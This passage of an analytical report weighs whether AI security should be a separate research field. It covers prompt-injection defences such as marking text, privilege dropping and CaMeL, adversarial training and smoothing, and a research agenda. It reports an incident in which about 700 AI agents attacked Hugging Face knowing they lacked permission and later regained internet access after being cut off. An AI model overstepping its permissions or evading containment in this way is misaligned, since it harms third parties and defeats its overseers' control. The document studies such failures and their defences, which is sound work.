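In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that the incident was primarily a security problem and that known methods would have prevented it. They also agree with safety researchers that preventing the next one is urgent and that thirty-year-old security methods won't be enough. They would put additional money into control (measures outside the model that limit what an agent can do) before alignment.

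The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if the agents had stopped when their task was impossible, or if OpenAI had contained them properly. Since either remedy would have been enough, the incident can't show which failure was the real one. The two sides disagree about which remedy will still work when agents are more capable.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer in a test after the incident. If agents would otherwise try in one run out of 100, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attempts in 20,000 runs from 200 to 2. Two attempts may still be too many if one succeeds and that agent tells the others how. Containment therefore has to hold even when nearly all agents behave well. This favours spending on control for now, though control may not be enough if agents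 become better at breaking out than engineers are at keeping them in.

### Intent when no human intended the attack

The title of Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, does not fit the intent criterion, under which an attack is not an accident. Yet "accidental attack" describes the event quite well. According to Straight Arrow, OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". People therefore intended an attack, but on a practice target.

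If only people's intentions count, the incident was an accident and belongs to safety. Lin and colleagues would probably classify it this way, since they list misaligned objectives under safety and their examples of adversaries are all people or organisations. But for Hugging Face there was an intruder, and cutting off its access was ordinary security work, which the company did before it knew whether a person was directing the agents.

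The agents' plans could also count as intentions. The agents chose a target, recognised that they had no permission, and carried on. Intent doesn't have to be malicious, so Sancho's objection that the agents had no malice doesn't settle the matter. A student who breaks into a school to find out how the teacher marks exams has still committed a break-in, even without wishing to hurt anyone. The harder objection is that nobody knows whether a language model has intentions in the ordinary sense, or how faithfully its written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. A company has to decide which team to call before these questions are answered.

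A more practical criterion is whether the source of the danger looks for another way when someone blocks it. A faulty scanner doesn't do this, but OpenAI's agents regained internet access soon after the company rebuilt the affected service in early July. Anything that searches like this calls for worst-case methods, whether it is a criminal, a Go-playing program or an agent trying to pass a test. The drawback is that this criterion covers much of what safety researchers already study, including models that learn to exploit the reward model used to train them.

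Classifying cases by what needs protecting works better here, but only after someone decides what counts as part of the system. The harm to Hugging Face affected the outside world, so it was a safety failure. The damage to OpenAI's research cluster affected the company's own systems, which seems to make it a security failure, but these agents were insiders, not the malicious outsiders that Qi and colleagues have in mind.

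The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues avoids the difficulty by counting the containment of hostile agents as AI security. The experts who set its priorities ranked the study of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, fifth for cost-effectiveness. The idea also comes from the safety side, since Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is a co-author. Another co-author, Everett Smith, discloses that his start-up develops tools for monitoring agents and could gain if the agenda is adopted.

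This definition is useful in practice because it includes a company's own agents among the possible attackers its security team must consider. The case of OpenAI's research cluster is close to a textbook self-attack, although Hugging Face, as a third party, fits the label less well. But the definition settles the case by listing it and leaves the division of labour open, and to that extent the agenda relabels the problem. Teaching a model to stop when its task is broken is alignment training, which security teams don't do. The two groups also measure success differently, so an agent that keeps trying to escape and never succeeds is a success for the containment team and a failure for the alignment team.

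OpenAI's response suggests a better division. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done to computer systems, while METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such inquiries should examine, among other things, whether agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse, and which training runs reinforced the behaviour. An ordinary investigation of a break-in would not cover the training runs.

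### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | By intent | By what needs protecting | Who should work on it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a useless result | Security | Security | Security researchers | Attack success rate, and separately how much the answers would help |
| Paying criminal | Neither | Safety | Abuse teams, banks and other likely targets | Crimes prevented and honest users refused |
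| Curious user | Depends on which intention counts | Safety, security or both | The team that studies ordinary use, then those who search for worst cases | Failures in ordinary use, and time to stop a public trick |
| False data | Safety for the clerk, security for the attacker | Safety for both, and also security for the attacker | Data specialists, with security staff until the cause is known | Share of wrong labels, and ability to find small harmful groups |
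| Hostile agents | Safety if only people have intentions | Safety for Hugging Face, unclear for OpenAI's own systems | Security and alignment teams together | How rarely agents try, and whether containment holds when they do |

A distinction is still useful if it sorts ordinary cases but leaves some borderline ones unclear. The useless jailbreak, the curious user and the false labels each resemble a case that is easy to classify, such as a jailbreak that yields a working weapon, a user who asks an innocent question and gets an insult, or a dataset with scattered typing errors.

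The intent criterion leaves out the criminal who pays for a useful product, although this case is not unusual. Adding misuse as a separate category would cover it without changing the rest of the definitions.

The hostile agents are the strongest case against the intent criterion. It assumes that anything able to plan around a defence is a person with a purpose, but in July 2026 about 700 agents were able to do so without one. Such cases may become more common as companies run more agents with more permissions. The difference between preparing for random failures and preparing for something that searches for a way through holds in all five cases, but intent no longer reliably shows which kind of preparation is needed.

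## Which defences are specific to AI systems

The fifth premise is that AI security has defences of its own. Developers can protect an AI system by changing the model, its inputs, or the software around it. Some of these defences have no counterpart in older security and others adapt ideas from the 1970s, but the new ones are not always more effective.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training changes the model's weights. Unlike ordinary training, it lets an imaginary attacker alter every example first, so it looks for

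w that minimises (1/n) · Σ max error(f(xᵢ + d, w), yᵢ)

Here "max" means the largest error over all alterations d that the threat model allows, such as changing each pixel value by at most e. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with its own testing tool, credits this approach to Madry and colleagues.

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, a program searches for the change to an image that most increases the model's error at its current weights. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit e, and repeats. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. If the search takes ten rounds, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

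In the toy spam filter, adversarial training catches some padded spam but also blocks some legitimate mail. The filter junks any message that scores above 2, and the words "prize" and "transfer" together score 3.5. Suppose the spammer may add two words. The inner search finds that "meeting" and "minutes", at −1.0 each, lower the score to 1.5. The outer step weakens those two weights to, say, −0.5 each, so the padded spam scores 2.5 and goes to the junk folder. A legitimate message about the minutes of a meeting on a prize transfer, which used to reach the inbox, now goes to the junk folder too. A spammer who writes "meeting" and "minutes" twice each still gets through, because the filter trained against only two extra words.

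Real image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, the figures were 78.80% and 62.12%, with changes of up to 4 steps. In both cases the attack made about one in five correct answers wrong. This is a large improvement over ordinary classifiers, which get almost everything wrong under the same attack.

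The best ordinary models classify 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. Part of their advantage comes from better network designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so later ones may do better. The robustness figures are fairly trustworthy because they come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original results were more than 10 percentage points too high.

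The hard part of adversarial training for language models is searching for attacks to train on. For image models, a limit on pixel changes defines which images the attacker may use, and gradients guide the search towards the worst of them, but no such limit defines the emails a stranger might write. Developers therefore have one model write attacks and train another on those that succeed, as OpenAI did for Atlas. The trained model learns to resist only the kinds of attack that the search can find, which helps explain why several such defences did well until Nasr and colleagues searched harder.

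Security teams have long attacked their own systems to find faults. Adversarial training does this too, but it repairs the faults by adjusting the model's weights, which makes it specific to learned models. Developers don't have to understand a fault to repair it this way, but this also means that nobody can say exactly which attacks the repair covers.

### A guarantee from noise

After adversarial training, a developer can report only that the attacks they tried did not work. Randomised smoothing can provide a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each copy, and have the classifier label them all. The label with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's answer. No change to the original image can alter this answer if its size is less than

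R = (s/2) · (Q(pA) − Q(pB))

where s is the noise level, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the two likeliest labels for a noisy copy. Q is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that Q(0.5) is 0.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Q(0.9) is about 1.28 and Q(0.1) about −1.28, so

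R = (0.5/2) · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the cloud. If the change is small, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues calculate the most votes that a change of each size could remove. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could reduce the share for "cat" from 90% to about 75% at worst, and the change would have to reach 0.64 before the share could fall to half.

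The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 steps out of 255 to a single value, or about 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by one step gives a change of size 1.5. The guarantee in the example therefore doesn't cover the barely visible change, spread over the whole image, that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool a classifier.

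The guarantee also doesn't cover other changes that exceed the radius, such as a large sticker on a stop sign or a photograph rotated by a few degrees. Within the radius, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong. An attacker may also be able to make the vote so close that the classifier often declines to answer, which is a failure of availability. The method works poorly for email, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

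The true probabilities are unknown, so the developer must estimate them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image to calculate a radius, which took 110 seconds per image. The chance that the radius was too large was at most 0.1%. Getting an answer without a radius took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, their classifier gave correct, guaranteed answers for 49% of test images and classified 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3, these figures were 12% and 44%. Later methods have improved on these results.

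An earlier version of smoothing took its mathematics from differential privacy, a data-protection method that adds noise to hide individual records. Cohen and colleagues later proved a stronger guarantee. But ordinary software security had no method for proving that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's answer.

### Marking text and filtering it

Developers can also change the text a model receives instead of changing the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tests three ways of marking outside text as data. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so an email reads "see^you^on^Friday". Encoding rewrites the text in a code, such as base64, that capable models can read. In each case, the developer's instructions explain the marking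 and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Tests of delimiters, datamarking and encoding used 1,000 documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without any marking, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, followed the instruction in more than half of the documents. Delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% when the model had to summarise the document, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its normal tasks but mostly did not harm GPT-4's performance.

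These were simple attacks, and Nasr and colleagues later broke this kind of defence with adaptive ones. Hines and colleagues foresaw some of the weaknesses. An attacker who knows the delimiters can copy them. If the system encodes text by replacing each letter with the one 13 places further on, an attacker can write "cnl" and the system will turn it into "pay". The team recommends choosing new random marks each time. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possible marks, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one. But the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found didn't need forged marks, because the text posed as a step in the user's own task.

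Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation based on tests of Google's model. Inserting a mark every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the phrases that trigger the attack, and the developers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, marking helps more by disrupting familiar attacks than by helping the model recognise whose text it is reading.

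The Microsoft team compares marking to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Moving the tones to a different frequency prevented accidental interference, but hackers could still imitate them to make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by sending control signals through a separate channel. The team would like language models to have such a channel but sees no straightforward way to add one to current designs.

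Filters try to recognise an attack and block it, much as spam filters and virus scanners do. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword them, and warns against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. Filters that use a model can recognise some rewordings, but attackers can fool that model too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test. An adaptive attack that added only separator tokens got past it every time.

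Attacks that filters block can still serve as a warning. David C recommends recording what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so a series of failed tool calls may give the security team time to react.

### Privileges that drop

Most of David C's advice concerns the system around the model. He tells designers to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, then limit those tools with ordinary code that doesn't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

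He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. This rule came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the Atlas agent would have lost the power to send mail as the user when it opened the stranger's email, so it could not have sent the resignation letter.

The rule closely resembles Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and may not then change anything at a higher level. They connect enforcing such rules to another old idea, the reference monitor, which is software that checks every action against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify.

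Applied strictly, the rule also stops the Atlas agent from sending the out-of-office reply the user asked for, because the agent can no longer send mail. More elaborate designs avoid this by separating the part of the system that reads outside text from the part that decides what to do.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit an agent. All six follow the principle that once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

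| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns only a simple value, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
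| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without any tools | Falsify the text that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a computer program for the task | Falsify data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

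In the recruitment example, map-reduce would limit a hostile CV's influence to its own assessment. The candidate might still get an undeserved score but could not change anyone else's or make the system send emails. Restricting the agent also takes away useful abilities. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can fix its query in advance, but then it can't revise the query after seeing the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure with current models.

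Asking the user to approve each action is simpler, and it works if the user pays attention. But people who have to approve many actions get tired. Even a careful person may miss confidential data that an attacker has hidden in a draft using invisible characters.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. To illustrate that pattern, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, roughly as follows:

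```
events = calendar.read(today)
text = reader("Format these events", events)
email.send(text, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

CaMeL fixes the plan, written as a program, before the system opens the calendar. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the day's events. Because outsiders can send calendar invitations, the interpreter labels the events as untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's labels record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

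The second line passes the events to the reader, a separate model with no tools, which turns them into readable text. The text inherits the events' labels. The planning model never receives the text and can refer to it only by name.

Before the third line sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The address is trusted because it comes from the user's request. If the program had taken it from an email, the policy could block the message or require the user's approval. The policy can also require that every recipient be allowed to read the data before it is sent, a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls permitted flow.

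When a system combines data, it must also combine their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a similar system called FIDES, orders labels so that combined data keep the strictest restrictions. A text is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. Suppose the user and John may both read about the board meeting, but only the user may read about the dentist's appointment. Only the user may then read the combined schedule, so the interpreter will not send it to John unless the user approves or the program leaves out the dentist's appointment.

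An attacker might send an invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward the client list to a stranger. The planning model never reads the description. The reader does and may follow the instruction, but it can't send email or open the client list, and its output can't add a line to the program. The attacker can still change what the email to John says. In the Atlas test, this design would have prevented the separate message to the chief executive, but the planted email might still have turned the out-of-office reply into a resignation letter.

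AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes ordinary tasks and prompt injections. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. This overhead is moderate for an assistant with access to a company's mail, but it may be too much for a product that has to answer instantly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that the delay makes many defences of this type impractical where speed matters.

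### Improvements and criticisms from 2026

The main complaint about these systems is that they also block legitimate work. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to agents that keep memory between requests. It reports that strict labels reduced the number of useful tasks the agent completed, because many ordinary tasks use data from outsiders in an important action, such as paying an invoice to the account number printed on it. The paper describes this loss as inherent to strong integrity protection. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects the loss, and found that a better arrangement reduced it, but only up to a point.

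The usual remedy is a controlled exception. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which lets restricted data out. The user endorses the account number on the invoice by checking it, and declassifies the dentist's appointment by agreeing to let John see it. Prudentia, a newer system, looks for a plan that needs fewer such exceptions and separates permission to trust the data from permission to act. Every exception also gives attackers an opportunity, since they may be able to persuade the user to approve a false account number.

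Writing the whole plan in advance is also difficult, because an agent that books a trip by clicking through websites, for example, can't know what the pages will offer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that has the agent prepare a plan with branches, each with its own restrictions, and blocks any route outside the plan. In tests on 361 computer tasks, a weaker agent with GPT-5 as its planner completed more tasks than it had without the defence, but agents that used Kimi K2.5 or Sonnet 5 throughout did worse with it.

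*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent continue planning as it works, but requires every program it writes to pass a type check before it runs. In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as number or date, and the checker rejects a program that uses the wrong one. In one example, an agent compiles a list of references that must come only from a certain database. The function that saves a reference accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only the database function can create them. If the agent invents a reference, the checker rejects the program and the agent has to try again. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. One version uses an unmodified information-flow control library built for ordinary programs.

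Secrets can also leak through an agent's choices. Suppose the program orders a taxi if the user's calendar shows a meeting with a lawyer that day. The taxi company never receives the calendar, but someone who knows the rule and sees the order learns about the meeting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES because its confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated similar ones in their own system. Computer scientists have studied this problem in ordinary programs for decades. It is harder to avoid with agents because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a language model mixes all its inputs, which obscures which of them influenced an answer.

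Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems normally label whatever the user types as trusted, but a user may paste in a stranger's text without noticing the instructions in it. Narisetty and colleagues add that one version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so untrusted data will be treated as trusted if a programmer forgets to label it.

The main criticism is that developers have mostly tested these systems on fixed lists of attacks, a method that made many model defences look much better than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent needs for its task. On a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test used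 only one attack template and one weak model. The researchers, who work for the company LaunchSafe, also did not try stronger attacks that use gradients.

### How much of this is new

Narisetty and colleagues trace the defences around the model to security principles from the 1970s, especially least privilege, or giving each program only the access it needs. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes label tracking as an extension of information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning set out in 1976. The defences inside the model draw less on older security work.

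| Defence | Older idea | What researchers had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attacking one's own system to find faults | A search for the worst input during training, with automatic changes to the weights |
| Randomised smoothing | Adding noise to protect private records | A proof that a clear vote will survive small changes |
| Marking outside text | Keeping control signals apart from voices | Marks that a model notices without losing the meaning |
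| Filters | Spam filters and virus scanners | Detectors that recognise rewordings |
| Dropping privileges | Biba's integrity model | A way to track whose text a model has read |
| CaMeL and similar systems | Least privilege and information-flow control | A planner that doesn't read outside text, and a reader without tools |

For agents that act, older security ideas offer the best case for dependable protection. If the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, an attacker who fools it completely still can't use it to send an email. A better-trained model may be fooled much less often, but the attacker can try again. This argument is based on how the systems work rather than a long record of tests, since adaptive attackers have tried much harder to break models than to break systems such as CaMeL.

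Adapting the old ideas still took some AI-specific research. Security engineers normally write permissions for a program whose task they know, but agents "do not compute fixed tasks", as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it. CaMeL therefore has a model write a new program for each request. But once the agent's work is written as a program, older tools may need little change, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their library.

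The old ideas help much less where the harm lies in the model's judgement, as in the recruitment example. To make the model itself resist attack, a company has to rely on methods such as adversarial training and smoothing. These methods, along with those for finding backdoors in a model's weights, are the defences most clearly specific to AI security, and so far they all offer only partial protection.

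The premise is therefore true, but it supports a separate field less than it seems to. Researchers have new defences that they can test and improve, and only people who understand machine learning could have developed most of them. But a company that wants to deploy an email agent safely this year will get more protection from limiting what the agent can do than from these defences, and that work mainly requires good security engineers.

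## Whether AI security should be a separate research field

The five premises describe a problem and some defences against it, but the conclusion is about how people should organise research. Advocates therefore need a further premise, that a separate field would handle the problem better than existing fields could, alone or together. Spam filtering shows why this premise doesn't follow from the other five. Spammers adapt to every filter, the filters learn from data, and nobody can patch one to stop all spam. Yet security engineers and machine learning specialists still do this work without a separate discipline for it.

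The word "field" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a body of knowledge that people in several departments share or a set of institutions with their own departments, funding programmes and job titles. The premises are good evidence that AI security is a field in the first sense, but they are little help in deciding who should employ the people who have that knowledge.

### Six marks of a field

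An established research field usually has its own objects of study, questions, methods, standards of evidence, training and institutions. Statistics is a partial exception, since it has hardly any objects of study of its own.

If AI security means securing AI systems, the field has a clear subject, which is protecting a learned model and the software around it from an adversary. The subject is much less clear under the broad definition in Gekker and colleagues' research agenda, which includes both containing hostile AI agents and running background checks on company staff.

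AI security has distinctive research questions, such as how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model and how a buyer can find out whether a model contains one. Someone who knows only software or only machine learning would struggle to answer either. Some of the field's methods are also distinctive, such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing, though others come from older security work.

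AI security differs most clearly from safety research in its standard of evidence. Qi and colleagues describe security evaluation as more binary. One adaptive attack that gets past a defence largely discredits it, whereas a safety measure can succeed by preventing most accidents. The value of a security test therefore depends on the strength of the attack it uses.

*AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small image classifier that correctly labels 79.3% of unaltered images. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255, accuracy falls to 19.7% under a quick attack that calculates the change once, and to 8.1% under one that refines it ten times. A developer who reported only the quick attack would make the model look more than twice as robust as it is.

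Researchers know this standard but often fail to meet it, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke twelve defences. Researchers also have no comparable standard for evidence from outside the laboratory, where reports rarely establish how often an attack worked or what the attacker gained.

Training in AI security is at an early stage. Yocam and colleagues argue that school frameworks for AI literacy teach pupils to understand and use AI, while cybersecurity frameworks predate the threats specific to AI. They propose six areas of skill, ranging from deciding when an AI tool may be used to attacking a model and judging a defence, and have built a browser-based course for American grades 6 to 8. They have no data from learners. Farlow's company runs a course in which cybersecurity staff train a model and then manipulate it. Both courses teach people who will mostly do other jobs, so they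 are better evidence that many people need this knowledge than that AI security needs its own profession.

Institutions are newer still. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo called AI security "a very nascent field". Farlow recalls that an AI Security Forum in 2023 was the first time she saw more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room. Speakers at the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* covered AI systems as insider threats, slow legislation in Washington, the biosecurity risks of biological models and AI on the battlefield. This breadth attracts people, but several of the talks would have suited a conference on safety, law or biosecurity just as well.

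Any count of AI security's papers, staff or funding depends on what the field includes. Including the 9,000 papers on adversarial examples that Carlini lists would make it a large field, but many of them were presumably written by people who thought of themselves as machine learning researchers.

### Catalogues, standards and existing controls

Shared vocabularies and lists of attacks also suggest that a field exists. The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines the main attacks on learned models and the defences against them. MITRE's ATLAS is a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, with real-world cases. Since 2023, OWASP has published a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. ETSI, the European standards body, has set baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems.

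Of these, only the NIST taxonomy treats attacks on machine learning as a separate subject. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its collection of techniques for attacking ordinary networks. OWASP's list follows the format of its older list for websites, and ETSI calls its requirements cybersecurity requirements.

NIST's newer guidance treats AI security even more plainly as an extension of existing controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI instead of creating a new one. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025). A company that followed it would deal with hostile prompts and stolen passwords in the same security programme.

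NIST is also writing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. It intends organisations to apply them alongside their existing controls and risk management. The profile is still a draft. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, the agency held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and is reviewing comments.

The vocabulary is still unsettled, even in NIST's profile. NIST reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop on the profile raised the need for a consistent taxonomy of AI. The agency's project page now uses "Super Intelligence" where the draft has "Artificial Intelligence", even in a passage about software that generates text and images.

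These documents are good evidence that companies can fit AI into existing security programmes, but weaker evidence about whether AI security should be a separate research field. A framework can require a company to test its model against attack, but somebody first has to work out what a good test is.

### Britain's renamed institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These risks come mostly from people using AI, not from attacks on AI systems, so the new name is poor evidence for the argument in the five premises.

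The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. It has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. It also helped produce the study of poisoned training data and sponsored the public attack competition described earlier, both of which are AI security in the narrow sense. But it has also studied political persuasion by language models, and in December 2025 it reported that nearly a tenth of British people used AI systems every week for emotional purposes. Few people would call such emotional use a security problem. The institute's record suggests that one organisation can do both safety and security research under either name.

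### How the agenda's authors chose their priorities

The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026, seems to have grown out of a project that Lahav and Nevo described in their talk. Lahav and Nevo also called for strategy, advocacy, funding and recruitment to build up the field. The agenda therefore comes partly from people who already wanted a field, so it is weak evidence that one is needed, though this doesn't count against its contents.

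The team invited 30 experts to scoping interviews, and five took part. The interviews informed a first list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven of them from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, the team merged duplicates, and the participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.

The researchers then replaced the five ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, and took the average. On this scale, moving from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. Suppose seven of ten experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. The ordinary average is 4.3, and the converted one is

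(7 × 10 + 3 × 100) / 10 = 37

If one more expert switches from 4 to 5, the ordinary average rises to 4.4, but the converted average rises to 46. The agenda's five most important priorities all score between 41.00 and 46.89, so one expert changing a rating could have reordered them.

To estimate cost-effectiveness, the team asked seven more experts how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The formula is

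cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 3 scores 10 if nobody is working on it, and 2 if four groups already are. The formula gives every existing programme the same weight, although one large programme may achieve more than ten small ones. Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed confidential work, especially in industry and government.

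| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI assets | 46.89 | A hub for AI security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 | Specifications for top-level red teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Playbooks for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
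| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs | 42.73 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | Research on AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Threat models of AI attacking its own infrastructure | 0.65 |

Very different projects do well in the two rankings. The resource hub comes first for cost-effectiveness, despite an importance score of only 8.75, because it would take little effort and have few rivals. Confidential computing ranks fourth for importance but scores 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

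A standard taxonomy ranks ninth for cost-effectiveness, with an importance score of 15.20. Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that changes with usage, surveys of how people use the terms, and workshops for researchers from machine learning security, AI safety, alignment and ethics. They warn against standardising too early and want these projects to document real disagreements instead of using definitions to hide them. This is sensible, because a glossary can prevent misunderstandings but can't settle whether the same researchers should study attacks and accidents.

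The commercial interests matter most for red teaming and auditing, both of which Irregular sells. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but the team listed them only under the most important priorities, to avoid listing them twice. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it, co-wrote the agenda.

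RAND's independent reviewers read the full disclosure and had to assess whether the methods could have favoured the company. The importance scores came from the workshop rather than from Irregular alone, but the organisers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Someone with no commercial interest might well recommend the same two things, since customers have few other ways to check a model. The conflict of interest therefore gives more reason to doubt the exact ranking than to reject the recommendations.

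### What the agenda leaves out

None of the 18 priorities is mainly about why models are easy to fool, how to make them resist hostile inputs or how to find a backdoor. If inherent weaknesses justify a separate field, one would expect its agenda to include such research. Gekker and colleagues call this work foundational but treat it as an early phase of the field.

The agenda fits the other premises better. Sharing incident reports could provide the missing evidence about how often real attackers succeed and what they gain. Security standards, auditing protocols and incident playbooks would adapt routine cybersecurity practice to AI. Better red teaming would help where safety researchers look only at average behaviour. Permission frameworks and formal verification (proving that an agent can't take certain actions) are defences around the model.

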